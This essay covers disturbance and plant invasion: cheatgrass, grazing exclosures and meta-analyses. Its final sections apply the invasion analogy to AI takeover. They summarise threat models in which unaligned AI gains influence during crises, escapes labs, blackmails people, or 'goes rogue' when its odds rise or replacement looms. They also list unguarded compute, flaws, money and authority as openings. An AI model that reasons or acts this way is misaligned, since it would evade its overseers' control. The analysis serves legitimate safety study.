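Sagebrush can shelter bunchgrasses as well as compete with them. Reisner, Doescher and Pyke (2015), in *Stress-gradient hypothesis explains susceptibility to Bromus tectorum invasion and community stability*, found that at moderately stressful sites this shelter helped the bunchgrasses and so reduced invasion. At the most stressful sites, the bunchgrasses depended on the shrubs to survive. A fire there would remove sagebrush, which competes with cheatgrass but also shelters the grasses that might have resisted it.

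### Burning land that cattle had not grazed

In 1936 researchers in south-eastern Oregon built three two-hectare exclosures (fenced areas that keep grazing animals out) in sagebrush pastures. Cattle continued to graze the land outside until 1990, eating a moderate 30–40% of the available forage. In September 1993 researchers burned plots inside and outside each exclosure.

Davies, Svejcar and Bates (2009), in *Interaction of historical and nonhistorical disturbances maintains native plant communities*, surveyed the plots more than a decade after the fire. Davies and other colleagues surveyed them again 19 to 22 years after the fire. Cheatgrass had invaded the long-ungrazed plots more heavily. The table gives the results of the later survey.

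| Measure, 19–22 years after the fire | Result |
|---|---|
| Cover of large bunchgrasses | 1.9 times as high on grazed plots |
| Cheatgrass cover | 1.7 times as high on ungrazed plots |
| Number of cheatgrass plants per area | 2.1 times as high on ungrazed plots |
| Cover of living soil crust | 2.3 times as high on grazed plots |
| Sagebrush cover | No clear difference |

The plots were similar before the fire. Cheatgrass covered less than 0.5% of the ground on both sides of the fences, and living plants did not differ in cover, density or yearly growth. The main difference was that the exclosures held about twice as much dead plant material by weight.

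Davies and colleagues infer that this material made the fire hotter around the bunchgrasses and killed more of them. The fuel's position may matter more than its weight, since the total weight of grass and herb fuel differed by only 15%, at 793 kg per hectare inside the fences and 689 outside. Studies of other exclosures found up to three times as much fuel on top of the bunchgrasses as on those in nearby grazed land. In a separate experiment, moderate grazing lowered the peak temperature and shortened the duration of heat at the crown, the part from which a bunchgrass regrows.

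The study covered only three sites, and nobody counted how many bunchgrasses the 1993 fire killed. The difference in cheatgrass had shrunk since the earlier survey, because cheatgrass had increased on the grazed plots and stayed about level on the others. Davies and colleagues suspect that seed blew in from the heavily invaded plots next door. Recent weather had also suited cheatgrass. Grazing before the fire may have only delayed the invasion, but the difference in bunchgrasses had not narrowed, which is some evidence against this.

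Fuel build-up can reconcile the two sets of results. Suppose a plot starts with 100 bunchgrasses, grazing kills some of them, and fire kills a larger share where there is more dead grass. All the figures below are invented.

| Grazing | Bunchgrasses before fire | Share killed by fire | Bunchgrasses after fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Moderate | 95 | 25% | 71 |
| Heavy | 40 | 10% | 36 |

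In years without fire, more grazing means fewer bunchgrasses, which matches what Reisner and colleagues found. After a fire, the moderately grazed plot has the most bunchgrass left, as in Oregon. The heavily grazed plot does badly with or without fire. The best level of grazing over a century depends on how likely a fire is and on whether a cheatgrass takeover ever reverses. If it rarely does, one severe fire could outweigh decades of slightly better protection on ungrazed land.

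Less than fifty years of grazing may be enough for this protection. Davies, Bates and colleagues (2021) compared ungrazed plots with plots that cattle had grazed moderately for five years, outside the growing season. The grazing helped to maintain plant diversity after a fire.

### Familiar and unfamiliar disturbances

Some ecologists expect invasions to follow changes in the usual pattern of disturbance more than disturbance itself, because native plants have had a long time to adapt to the fires or grazing animals of their region. Others have tested this idea worldwide. On this view, a fire every two centuries should do little harm in sagebrush country, but a fire every few decades, or a herd of cattle, should help invaders.

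Cheatgrass has made the interval between fires much shorter than historical estimates, and sagebrush recovers too slowly to keep up. But Fusco and colleagues also cite a 2016 study of the western Great Plains, where the native grasses are adapted to fire and past wildfires did not promote cheatgrass.

The Oregon exclosures are an exception. Large grazing animals were scarce there in recent prehistory and fires were infrequent, so the plots without cattle that burned once were closest to the historical pattern. Yet cheatgrass invaded them more than the grazed plots. Moderate cattle grazing, the unfamiliar disturbance, seems to have protected the native plants. A single fire can also be enough to harm a plant community. *Non-native grass invasion drives biodiversity loss after a single fire* examines places that had burned only once since 1984, between 4 and 32 years after the fire, and attributes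 their loss of biodiversity to invading grasses.

A defender of the idea could reply that cheatgrass has made the old fires unfamiliar. Native plants once had decades to recover after a fire, but fires now occur among the seeds of a fast-growing annual. This reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the claim that a familiar frequency of fire is safe. The number of surviving bunchgrasses explains both the Oregon result and the harm from heavy grazing, without reference to what is normal for the region.

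### Seeding burned land

After a fire, land managers often sow perennial grasses and shrubs, hoping they will take up the surplus before cheatgrass does. This resembles the experiments in which native plants got a head start, except that managers cannot delay the invader, whose seeds may already be in the soil. USGS's *Firelight* describes how the federal Bureau of Land Management used both seed and herbicide after the Soda Fire burned nearly 280,000 acres (about 1,100 km²) in south-western Idaho. The herbicide is meant to suppress annual grasses while the sown plants establish.

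Such efforts have not halted cheatgrass across the region. Davies and colleagues wrote in 2016 that sagebrush communities like those in Oregon were costly and difficult to restore, and that no cost-effective technique existed even to control cheatgrass over the large areas it had invaded. *A regional simulation modeling framework for evaluating invasive annual grass management* (Orning, Tarbox and colleagues, 2026) reports that invasive annual grasses are still spreading. The regional trend does not show how well seeding works on any one burn. More than half of the sagebrush region resists cheatgrass dominance even if it burns, so a seeded site that stays free of cheatgrass might have done so without seeding, and a fair test would compare it with similar burned ground that managers left unseeded.

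Burned land is hard to restore partly because of the timing of rain. A fire may leave plenty of unused nitrogen, but sown seeds also need water in their first seasons. Koshmrl (2026), in *Drought delivers ‘worst case scenario’ for fire scar recovery*, describes how landowners and rangeland specialists in Wyoming's Bighorn Basin have struggled to restore land after the Red Canyon Fire. Cheatgrass also suffers in drought, but its seed bank and rapid growth let it respond when rain returns.

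Planting young sagebrush avoids the risky seedling stage but takes much more labour. Koshmrl (2026) reports in *Restoring Wyoming’s largest 2026 fire scar, one sagebrush seedling at a time* that volunteers and government agencies were planting seedlings on a 16,000-acre (about 65 km²) burn in Wyoming in October 2026. Wildlife will not be able to rely on the area for a long time.

Managers also disturb land when they clear strips of vegetation, called fuel breaks, to slow fires and give crews a place to work. *Invasion resistance varies by fuel break type in sagebrush ecosystems* (2026) warns that clearing and maintaining these strips may spread annual grasses. After a fire, managers usually keep livestock off the land for two years so that plants can recover. A University of Idaho study questions that practice, according to Western Livestock Journal's *U of I study questions two-year grazing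 rest after rangeland fires* (2026). A fixed period is hard to justify if bunchgrasses recover at different speeds in different places.

Smith and colleagues argue that managers should act earlier, by protecting lightly invaded land and limiting the seed supply instead of concentrating on fire suppression and restoration. They found that the places most likely to change after fire already had more annual plants, which supports this argument. But acting earlier requires finding cheatgrass while it is scarce, when satellites detect it poorly. News From The States' *Cheatgrass is invading the best sagebrush left in the West* (2026) describes Wyoming field crews who found that satellite-based models predict trace amounts of cheatgrass in too many places and often miss sparse cheatgrass among other plants. The crews planned to check about 400 random points on foot to improve the models.

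## Meta-analyses and global surveys of disturbance

The cheatgrass evidence comes mostly from one dry region with one dominant invader, and the Buxton plots lie on a single hillside. To find out whether disturbance helps invaders in general, ecologists pool results from many studies or compare many sites. Lowry, Rollinson and colleagues (2013), in *Biological invasions*, found 2,398 relevant studies published up to September 2011, 58% of them about what causes invasions. Disturbance was among the hypotheses researchers studied most often, along with the invaders' competitive ability and the number of species in the invaded community.

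### From counting studies to averaging them

The simplest way to pool studies is to count how many found a statistically significant effect and how many did not. Lowry and colleagues warn that such counts can mislead, because small studies often miss real effects. According to *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude (Type M)* (2023), after correcting for publication bias, studies in ecology and evolutionary biology typically have about a 15% chance of detecting the effect they test. If twenty such studies tested a real effect, only about three would detect it, and the count would wrongly suggest that there was no effect.

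A meta-analysis, like the one by Halassy and colleagues on head starts, instead converts each result to an effect size on a common scale. It then averages the effect sizes, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. If sixteen equally precise, independent studies measure the same effect, the standard error of their average is a quarter of each study's.

Averaging many studies does not remove an error they share. If disturbed sites tend to lie near roads and receive more seeds, comparisons of disturbed and undisturbed sites will overstate how much disturbance opens a community to invaders. This is a serious concern here because 46% of the studies that Lowry and colleagues classified were field observations and only 18% were field experiments.

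### What non-native and native plants gain on average

*Non-native plant species benefit from disturbance* (Jauni, Gripenberg and Ramula, 2015) pooled studies comparing disturbed and undisturbed sites. Non-native plants were significantly more diverse and abundant at the disturbed sites, while a parallel analysis found no such difference for native plants. Grazing and human disturbance increased non-native plants more than other types of disturbance did.

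Disturbance may harm natives despite this result, because native plants include both the residents that a fire kills and some of the newcomers that sprout afterwards, and these losses and gains may cancel out. A non-native species that was scarce before the fire has few plants to lose. The pooled result therefore does not refute the claim by Davis and colleagues that native and non-native newcomers get in by the same process.

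The large effect of grazing agrees with the prediction that bringing in grazing animals makes a community more invasible. But livestock also carry seeds in their coats and dung, and people carry seeds on vehicles and in soil, so propagule pressure may account for part of both effects.

The pooled data can't fully separate the influence of disturbance type from other differences between the studies. The effect on non-natives also varied with habitat, study length, and whether the study was observational or experimental, and all of these were correlated with the type of disturbance. If most grazing studies were long observations of grassland, for example, an analyst couldn't tell whether grazing or study length explained a large effect.

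### A survey of 200 sites

Moles, Flores-Moreno and colleagues (2012), in *Invasions*, argued that ecologists had widely accepted the link between disturbance and invasion despite equivocal evidence. They used data from 200 sites around the world to compare how well invasion was predicted by disturbance itself and by change in the disturbance regime, the usual pattern of disturbance at a site. A meadow that sheep have grazed for centuries is disturbed but its regime has not changed, whereas people who start putting out every fire in a dry forest reduce disturbance and change the regime.

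Disturbance and change in the disturbance regime each explained no more than 7% of the variation in how much introduced species contributed to plant cover or to the number of species. Change in the regime explained about twice as much as disturbance, which implies that disturbance explained at most about 3.5%.

Explained variation measures how much better someone could predict invasion at each site by knowing about disturbance:

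explained variation = 1 − (variance left after using the predictor ÷ total variance)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If a predictor explains 7% of the variance, 93% remains, and the typical error falls to the square root of that, about 96% of its original size. Using the predictor instead of guessing the worldwide average for every site would therefore reduce the typical error by less than 4%.

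The comparison somewhat supports the idea that unfamiliar disturbances matter more than familiar ones. But so little variation is explained that exceptions such as the Oregon exclosures are not surprising. Also, when a disturbance regime changes, people have often begun to use the land differently, and they may have brought seeds with them.

### A threefold risk that explains 6% of the variation

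The meta-analysis reports an effect size, which is the average difference between disturbed and undisturbed sites, while the survey reports how much of the total variation among sites disturbance explains. This is why their results seem to conflict.

In an invented survey of 200 sites, half are disturbed. Invaders dominate 30 of the 100 disturbed sites and 10 of the 100 undisturbed ones, so disturbance triples the risk. Scoring a dominated site as 1 and any other site as 0 gives an overall mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 within the disturbed group and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 within the undisturbed group, for an average of 0.15. Disturbance therefore explains 1 − 0.15/0.16, or about 6%, of the variance.

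Knowing whether a site is disturbed does not help in guessing whether invaders dominate it. Most disturbed sites and most undisturbed sites are free of invaders, so the best guess for every site is "not dominated". A manager who can afford to protect only some sites could still do well by choosing disturbed ones, where the risk is three times as high.

The explained variation also depends on which sites are surveyed. In the table, the threefold risk stays the same while either the prevalence of disturbance or the number of sites that receive any invader seeds changes.

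| Invented survey | Dominated, if disturbed | Dominated, if undisturbed | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the sites disturbed, seeds reach all | 30% | 10% | 6.3% |
| One site in ten disturbed, seeds reach all | 30% | 10% | 3.4% |
| Half the sites disturbed, seeds reach one in five | 6% | 2% | 1.0% |

The bottom row may help explain the gap between the two real results. Jauni and colleagues limited their conclusion to non-native plants already present in the community. Researchers who want to study an invader usually go where it grows, so disturbance at those sites can affect it. In a broad survey, many open sites may have few invaders because few seeds have arrived. Results from places already invaded therefore overstate how much disturbance would matter at a site chosen at random.

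*Interaction of Species Traits and Environmental Disturbance Predicts Invasion Success* cites a review by Lozon and MacIsaac that associated disturbance with 56% of invasions by exotic species. The share was 68% for plants and 28% for animals. The lower figure for animals is consistent with Davis and colleagues' suggestion that animal invaders may depend less on unused resources.

Such shares are hard to interpret without knowing how common disturbance is. Disturbance triples the risk in both the top and middle rows of the table, but 75% of the dominated sites are disturbed in the top row and only 25% in the middle row. If 68% of all the places that plants could have invaded were disturbed, the 68% for plant invasions would be no evidence that disturbance helps plants invade.

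Much of the variation that disturbance leaves unexplained may come from differences in how communities respond to it. Pearson and colleagues found that digging raised exotic cover in Montana but not in La Pampa. A survey that records only whether the ground was dug would average the two results. The theory of fluctuating resources predicts such differences, so the low percentages are stronger evidence against the simple disturbance hypothesis than against the resource theory. They don't confirm the resource theory, though, and a fairer test would measure resource supply and uptake at a few hundred sites.

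Moles and colleagues recommended considering many variables at once, including how a site has changed. Most of the studies Lowry and colleagues reviewed examined only one hypothesis. Such a study may show that disturbance matters, but not how much it matters compared with seed supply or climate.

### Six drivers of vulnerability

Ibáñez, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing vulnerability and resistance to plant invasions*, took in more possible causes. They collected 506 observations from 214 publications on land and wetland plants, and sorted them by the driver that seemed to make the community vulnerable:

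- disturbance
- an increase in resources
- a decrease in resources
- lack of biotic resistance, meaning that the native plants competed too weakly to keep invaders out
- lack of natural enemies
- a difference in propagule availability, such as many invader seeds and few native ones

Disturbance was the most common driver, with 205 observations, but this count reflects what researchers have studied more than what causes invasions. Ibáñez and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A fire that kills grass and releases nitrogen could belong under disturbance, increased resources or lack of biotic resistance.

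For each observation they compared a more invaded site with a less invaded one in the same kind of community:

effect size = (performance at high invasion − performance at low invasion) ÷ average performance

For example, if an invader covers 30% of the first site and 10% of the second, its effect size is 20/20 = 1. If natives cover 30% of the first site and 50% of the second, their effect size is −20/40 = −0.5.

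Native plants declined strongly under only two of the drivers, propagule availability and lack of biotic resistance. Under the others, including disturbance, their response was neutral or positive. In wetlands, however, disturbance was associated with a strong decline in native plants. Invasive plants outperformed natives after disturbance only when people had caused it, for instance through pollution or trampling.

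An invader with more propagules available can harm natives even if it competes no better than they do. If most of the seeds that reach a clearing belong to an invader, the clearing will probably fill with that invader even if native seedlings would do equally well there. Ibáñez and colleagues therefore recommend supplying native seed after a disturbance and helping natives to establish early, which is consistent with Halassy and colleagues' finding that a head start helps.

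The results for resources support Davis and colleagues less strongly than they appear to. Invasive plants performed much better at the more invaded sites where resources had increased or decreased, and they outperformed natives where light or nutrients had increased. But the formula always gives invaders a positive effect size, because the more invaded site is by definition the one where they do better. The natives' response is more informative, but only 189 of the 506 observations included it, and none of these recorded how natives responded to extra water.

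Invasive plants also outperformed natives in a few cases where water had decreased. This seems to conflict with the German experiment in which drought reduced the number of invaders, but the category of decreased water does not distinguish a drought that the residents survive from one that kills them. Stress does not always favour invasive plants, either. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Native Plant Species Are More Resistant Than Invasive Aliens*, grew ten pairs of related invasive and native species in 1,460 pots and exposed them to up to six stresses, including drought, salt and herbicide. Both groups lost more biomass as the stresses accumulated, and the invasive plants were more sensitive. However, each plant grew alone, so no invader could benefit from damage to its neighbours.

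To test disturbance more directly, Ibáñez and colleagues also compared sites with and without it, regardless of which was more invaded. The results varied a lot, and both invasive and native plants tended to do better with disturbance. In 16% of the records, invaders were more dominant at sites without disturbance. These results come from publications about vulnerability or resistance to invasion, and the search was not designed to find every study of disturbance. 58% of the observations came from the United States.

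Ibáñez and colleagues left out studies that recorded only whether an invader was present, because its absence might mean that no seeds had arrived. This was sensible for studying resistance, but it means that their results mostly concern how far an invasion goes once it has begun, rather than whether one begins.

### Results that never reach print

A meta-analysis can also overstate an effect if researchers or journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones. Small studies make this worse because they often have little chance of detecting the true effect, and then usually reach statistical significance only if chance makes the effect look large. The 2023 analysis of publication bias estimates that effect sizes in ecology and evolutionary biology are exaggerated 2.7-fold before correcting for the bias and 4.4-fold after. Hypothetically, if digging raised invader cover by 5 percentage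 points, a 4.4-fold exaggeration would mean that a typical significant study reported an increase of about 22 points.

These figures describe individual studies across two whole fields, so they don't justify dividing Jauni and colleagues' result by 4.4. They are also based on the assumption that all the studies in a meta-analysis share one true effect, which is doubtful when the same digging has different results in Montana and La Pampa.

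Other syntheses of invasion research give further grounds for caution. Jeschke and colleagues (2012) found that support for six well-known invasion hypotheses had declined over time. Disturbance was not one of the six, but early studies of it may also have been unusually favourable. Pooling many studies doesn't remove this problem. In *Invasion impacts in terrestrial ecosystems*, Thakur, Gu and colleagues (2025) pooled 775 studies of the effects of invaders on ecosystems, rather than the causes of invasion. They found signs of publication bias in one of their two most consistent results, an increase in greenhouse gas emissions.

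The difference between natives and non-natives in the 2015 meta-analysis only partly protects against this bias. If researchers published a study for its striking result on an invader and also reported the native plants, the bias would inflate the average for non-natives but leave the average for natives about right. The survey of 200 sites is less exposed because it analyzed its sites together and did not depend on a separate significant result from each.

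*Exploring the complex pre-adaptations of invasive plants to anthropogenic disturbance* (2024) calls disturbance one of the key drivers of plant invasions worldwide. As evidence, it cites a finding that regions with more farmland, denser populations and higher income per person have relatively more naturalised and invasive plant species. These regions probably also import more plants and goods, and more seeds with them.

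## Arguments that an unaligned AI would gain ground in a crisis

The claim that a war, crash or other crisis would help an unaligned AI system rests on arguments, because nobody has tested it in field experiments. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano argued that an unrecoverable AI catastrophe would probably come during "some period of heightened vulnerability", such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

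### From dependence to collapse

Christiano's argument starts with training, in which developers search through many possible ways for a system to behave and keep those that score well. Some of these might aim at gaining influence, and they would score well too, because doing good work is a good way to get influence. Christiano did not know how often this would happen, but he thought such systems would be hard to remove. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy also rewards systems that only seem so.

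From there, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless, while people automate more of the economy, the police and the armed forces.
2. Eventually people could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once.
3. This changes the incentives. An influence-seeking system now gains more by securing influence after a collapse than by cooperating with existing institutions.
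4. A war or cyberattack causes a local shock, and a few automated systems fail.
5. Their failures put other systems in conditions unlike those of their training, so these fail as well. Frightened people add mistakes of their own.
6. After the collapse, capable influence-seeking systems remain, and people probably cannot get rid of them.

Machines can fail together. Bill Hilf, a former technology executive who chairs the board of the AI institute Ai2, cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million machines in July 2024. That crash came from one fault repeated on many machines, whereas Christiano described different systems failing because others had failed.

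He gave two reasons for expecting the collapse during a crisis. A crisis would supply the local shock, and it would also be the first time that recovery was impossible. The strength of the second reason depends on the pace of change. As an invented example, suppose society's capacity to recover starts at 100, falls by 2 a year as people depend more on AI, and becomes inadequate at 50. Without a crisis, it reaches 50 after 25 years. From year 15 onwards, a crisis that temporarily removes 20 units would be enough to make it inadequate. If each year has a 20% chance of such a crisis, the chance of at least one in those ten years is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If capacity instead falls by 10 a year, there are only two years in which a crisis would make the difference, and the chance drops to 36%.

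In both cases, capacity would have reached 50 without a crisis, so the crisis hastens the collapse but does not cause it. Christiano also described routes with no crisis, such as one in which military leaders might issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. In reply to a reader, he listed war among the factors that would make the risk worse and distinguished these from the risk itself. His essay therefore gives only limited support to the claim that an unaligned system needs a crisis.

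Crises would matter more if they did lasting damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which small disruptions add up and weaken society's resilience, until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. A society that recovered fully after each disruption might never reach that point.

Christiano's influence-seekers also differ from an unaligned system that arrives late, because they already have jobs, permissions and people's trust when the crisis begins. In ecological terms, they are residents with a hidden fault. In the bacterial experiment on timing, an invader present before a disturbance did better than one that arrived well after it. A late AI system would have to gain access, find somewhere to run and avoid detection before the defenders recovered.

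### A trigger inside the system

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, places the trigger for loss of control in the AI system rather than in an outside shock. Society enters a "state of vulnerability" when an advanced system has enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could get them by itself. People might create this state by giving systems more access under competitive pressure, or a system might do so by exploiting security flaws. Loss of control then needs a catalyst, which is always a malfunction, either goals that differ from what people intended or an ordinary technical fault.

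On this account, a war matters only indirectly, because it might lead people to put a system in a new setting or give it new permissions. The playbook treats every such change as another chance for a loss of control. It concludes that people should assume a state of vulnerability will eventually lead to a loss of control, unless someone can guarantee that the chance of a catalyst is zero.

This is a reasonable precaution, but it is too strong as a prediction. If the chance of disaster stays at 1% a year, disaster is almost certain in the long run, but if it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance never exceeds 2%. The outcome therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than systems gain access, and a crisis could affect both rates.

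Detailed scenarios are also scarce. The playbook reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage.

### Copying the other side's strategy

In another 2019 essay, *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano considered a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that humans could then expect to keep their share. If they split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, nothing would favour the AI over any one group, so all 100 parties should expect equal shares.

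This requires that, whatever the AI does to gain long-run influence, an equally large group of humans can do something similar. ("Stealing" a strategy means copying it.) If an unaligned AI makes money on the stock market, for instance, an aligned AI can make similar trades for its owner.

The two essays are compatible because they describe different worlds. The collapse happens where efforts to align AI have widely failed, which Christiano called the most important way strategy-stealing could break down. People cannot copy a strategy that needs a capable AI if every capable AI they can build is unaligned. A late unaligned system, by contrast, faces aligned systems that hold most of the resources, and the strategy-stealing assumption fits that situation best.

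Whether the 99% share would survive a shock depends on what the shock does. In the invented cases below, one side starts with 99 units and the other with 1.

| Shock | Aligned side | Unaligned side | Unaligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Half of everything is destroyed | 49.5 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Half of the aligned side's resources are destroyed | 49.5 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 aligned units fall idle, and each side takes 5 | 94 | 6 | 6% |

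Even a very one-sided disaster only doubles the unaligned share. A much smaller shock that leaves resources intact but unclaimed multiplies that share by six, if the unaligned system takes far more than its proportional share of them. If the two sides divided the 10 idle units in proportion to what they still held, the unaligned share would rise only to about 1.1%. Strategy-stealing therefore still works after a shock if the aligned side can reclaim idle resources as fast, relative to its size, as the unaligned system can take them.

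A crisis also changes what people spend their resources on. Christiano noted that if humans put only a tenth of their resources into long-run influence, an AI with 1% of all resources that puts in everything might gain 10% of the influence. People in a war or famine would presumably put even less into long-run influence. Christiano thought the AI's advantage would mostly be a one-time gain, which the majority might take back, for example by taxing savers.

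Christiano concluded that the assumption is not really true but is close enough to the truth to act on. He added that a large majority need not copy a minority, because it can stop the minority from doing harm. War threatens this defence more than it threatens copying, because the majority is made up of many parties. Governments at war may be unable to agree on which systems to shut down, or may suspect that a warning is a trick.

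The assumption also concerns shares of long-run influence, so it does not rule out an unaligned AI keeping a small share. A system that holds 1% of influence forever resembles a plant that persists in a meadow despite a competitive disadvantage. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm the system can do with its 1%. The assumption may also fail without a crisis. In a talk on the long-term future, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that even if people solve alignment, good values may lose out to values that favour growth and power for their own sake.

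### Systems that cause the crisis

An unaligned system might not have to wait for a war or a shortage if it can start one. This is a serious objection to strategy-stealing, because people who want to stay alive cannot copy every destructive strategy. Christiano raised part of this objection. An AI that cares only about making paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, which would harm humans but not the AI. The 1% might also threaten to destroy the world unless they received half of it. He had no firm view on how serious such threats were, but could imagine them being a big deal.

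Taylor's argument applies to games in which the players' shares always add up to the same total. Wars don't meet this condition, because they can leave everyone with less. A system that cares little about the total has an advantage whenever players threaten each other, even if nobody carries out a threat.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a "blitz" in which an AI system escapes from a laboratory and quickly attacks. It might disrupt power, finance and communications networks, or blackmail people on a large scale. It would probably aim to cause enough chaos to survive and gather resources, for instance by paying or blackmailing people to build robots.

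Some people argue that an unaligned AI would not attempt such an attack because it might well fail. The essay replies that a system might try anyway, either because it is overconfident or because it prefers a small chance of success to certain deletion. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning.

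An AI that caused a crisis to gain ground would resemble the invader in the grass-fire cycle, which helps to cause the disturbance that benefits it. But cheatgrass seeds can grow after a fire, whereas an AI system that brings down the power grid may switch off its own machines. Discussing threats to humans, Christiano made the similar point that machines' dependence on complex infrastructure may be as much of a weakness as people's dependence on ecosystems. A system that could bring down a continent's grid without harming itself would also be so powerful that it would hardly need a crisis. Causing one seems most useful to a weaker system that can set off something larger, perhaps by forging a message during a military stand-off.

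AI may also make crises more common without any system intending to. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that the risk of all-out war will rise during an AI takeoff, when AI automates research and speeds up technological progress. New military technologies would arrive quickly, and some of the conditions that now keep the peace would disappear. If so, crises would tend to coincide with the appearance of many new AI systems, much as Davis and colleagues expected invasions when an opening coincides with a supply of seeds.

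### Carlsmith's vulnerability conditions

In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith describes "global vulnerability" conditions, in which humans stay in power only because they successfully restrict what AI systems can do, because systems with a real chance of seizing power choose not to, or through some mix of the two. A vulnerability is local if failure would let a system do something less drastic, such as tamper with its own training but not escape.

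Carlsmith distinguishes several kinds of vulnerability. A takeover might be almost certain to succeed or just have a reasonable chance, and it might need one system or many, which might cooperate or act separately. These distinctions help to show what a crisis could change, because Carlsmith treats the chance of success as one important factor in whether a system with long-term goals would "go rogue", meaning seek power that nobody intended it to have. The other is how its goals rank three outcomes: succeeding, failing, and continuing its normal work.

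These factors fit a simple inequality. Let S, F and N be the values of success, failure and normal work by the system's own goals, with S reduced by any aversion to what the system must do along the way. If p is the chance of success, going rogue is the better option when

p > (N − F) / (S − F)

Suppose that S is 100, F is 0 and N is 60, so the system needs at least a 60% chance of success for going rogue to be worthwhile. If a crisis raises its chance from 40% to 70%, going rogue becomes the better option even though the system's goals have not changed. This is essentially the change of incentives in Christiano's argument. Ord's point concerns N. If the system expects its developer to replace it soon, N might fall to 20, and a 40% chance would be more than enough even in calm times. Better monitoring during a crisis would lower p and make normal work the better option again.

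Other AI systems are a doubtful safeguard. Carlsmith thinks people may avoid a single dominant AI if other powerful systems act as a check on it. But those systems might join it or go rogue separately, and similar training methods could give systems from different companies similar faults. A war they could all observe might push several past their thresholds for going rogue in the same week, even if they didn't communicate.

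Carlsmith expects AI development to lead to some global vulnerability condition by default, even without a crisis. In his terms, a shock matters if it weakens the restrictions on what AI systems can do, for example because the people who enforce them have lost their jobs.

### Unused compute, flaws, money and authority

Neither Christiano nor Carlsmith uses the ecologists' formula of supply minus uptake. Applying it to AI is an analogy, and no experiment supports it. In the AI analogy, uptake includes whatever aligned systems and human defenders use, guard or repair. The formula is useful for separating shocks that would help a newcomer from those that would not.

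| Resource | Supply | Uptake | What a newcomer could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips with power and a network connection | Customers' work, locks and monitoring | Machines that nobody uses or watches |
| Software flaws | Flaws that attackers could find | Repairs | Flaws that nobody has fixed |
| Money | Funds that someone could move online | Spending and account checks | Poorly guarded accounts |
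| Authority | Decisions that people hand to AI | Human review and checks by aligned systems | Decisions that nobody reviews |

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* proposes that aligned systems should occupy important parts of the economy to deny resources to hostile ones, which is probably the closest idea in the AI literature. The essay also gives two reasons for doubt. Law-abiding systems cannot occupy illegal niches such as theft, and an AI might need very few resources to take over. The second doubt applies to the whole analogy, because the amount of unused compute would hardly matter if a few rented servers were enough.

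Some invented figures for compute show how the kind of shock changes the result.

| Situation | Supply | Uptake | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Crash: customers and security staff leave, machines stay on | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| Power loss: only well-guarded essential work continues | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Power returns before the customers and staff do | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| A government seizes some chips, and owners guard the rest | 80 | 80 | 0 |

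A crash is the clearest case of a shock that raises availability, because it reduces the use of compute without destroying the chips. For the same reason, a bankruptcy gives a newcomer a better opening than a missile strike does. A crash might also make compute cheaper, so that a system with stolen money could rent some like any other customer. But idle chips use electricity, and an owner short of cash has a good reason to switch them off. Supply would then fall along with uptake, and the opening would be much smaller than the table suggests.

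Like drought in a meadow, power loss leaves few resources for anyone while it lasts, but may create an opening afterwards. An unaligned AI could gain ground if the machines come back before the people who monitor them. A long war could produce the conditions in every row of the table, in different places.

Wars may have their clearest effect on authority. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the US Department of Defense adopted a strategy in January 2026 that aims for an "AI-first" force and accepts some risk for speed. China's army is also looking to put language models into its command and intelligence systems. These plans show that militaries face pressure to hand more tasks to AI even before a major war. Authority would be left unused, in the table's sense, if officers stopped reviewing what the systems do, but the plans don't show that this will happen.

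The analogy fits software flaws less well. Any number of attackers can exploit the same flaw, whereas nitrogen is used up. Unfixed flaws also accumulate. Suppose that people discover 100 flaws a week and repair 95. If a crisis halves the repairs for eight weeks, the backlog grows by 420 instead of 40. The extra flaws remain when the staff return and repair 95 a week again, so the opening would last beyond the crisis, until people did more repair work than usual.

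An AI system can also exchange one resource for another more easily than a plant can. It can exploit a flaw to steal money and then rent compute with it. The ecologists' rule that only the limiting resource matters would therefore apply less strictly to AI, and guarding compute well might achieve little if money were easy to steal.

### How quickly defenders could respond

Hilf argues from ecology that more frequent disturbances erode the advantages of dominant species, and that the same is now happening to dominant businesses. Field evidence is mixed, since digging helped exotic plants in Montana but not in La Pampa, where the native plants recovered faster. If AI systems resemble plants in this respect, how quickly the aligned side recovers matters at least as much as the number of shocks.

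Aligned systems might recover much faster than people do. They could check all idle machines within minutes, move customers' work onto them and repair flaws overnight. The opening would then be short, even after a severe shock. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a late unaligned system would gain much from a crisis.

But defenders who work quickly may still recover slowly. In Hilf's account, CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update within 78 minutes, yet recovery took days. Defenders may also lack permission to act. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a defensive AI, unlike a hostile one, has to obey the law. A private security company may have few legal powers outside its clients' own servers, and a police system could act only within its own country and only after a crime. If a cloud company went bankrupt and a court needed three weeks to decide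 who controls its machines, an aligned system that could secure them in a minute might still have to wait for the decision.

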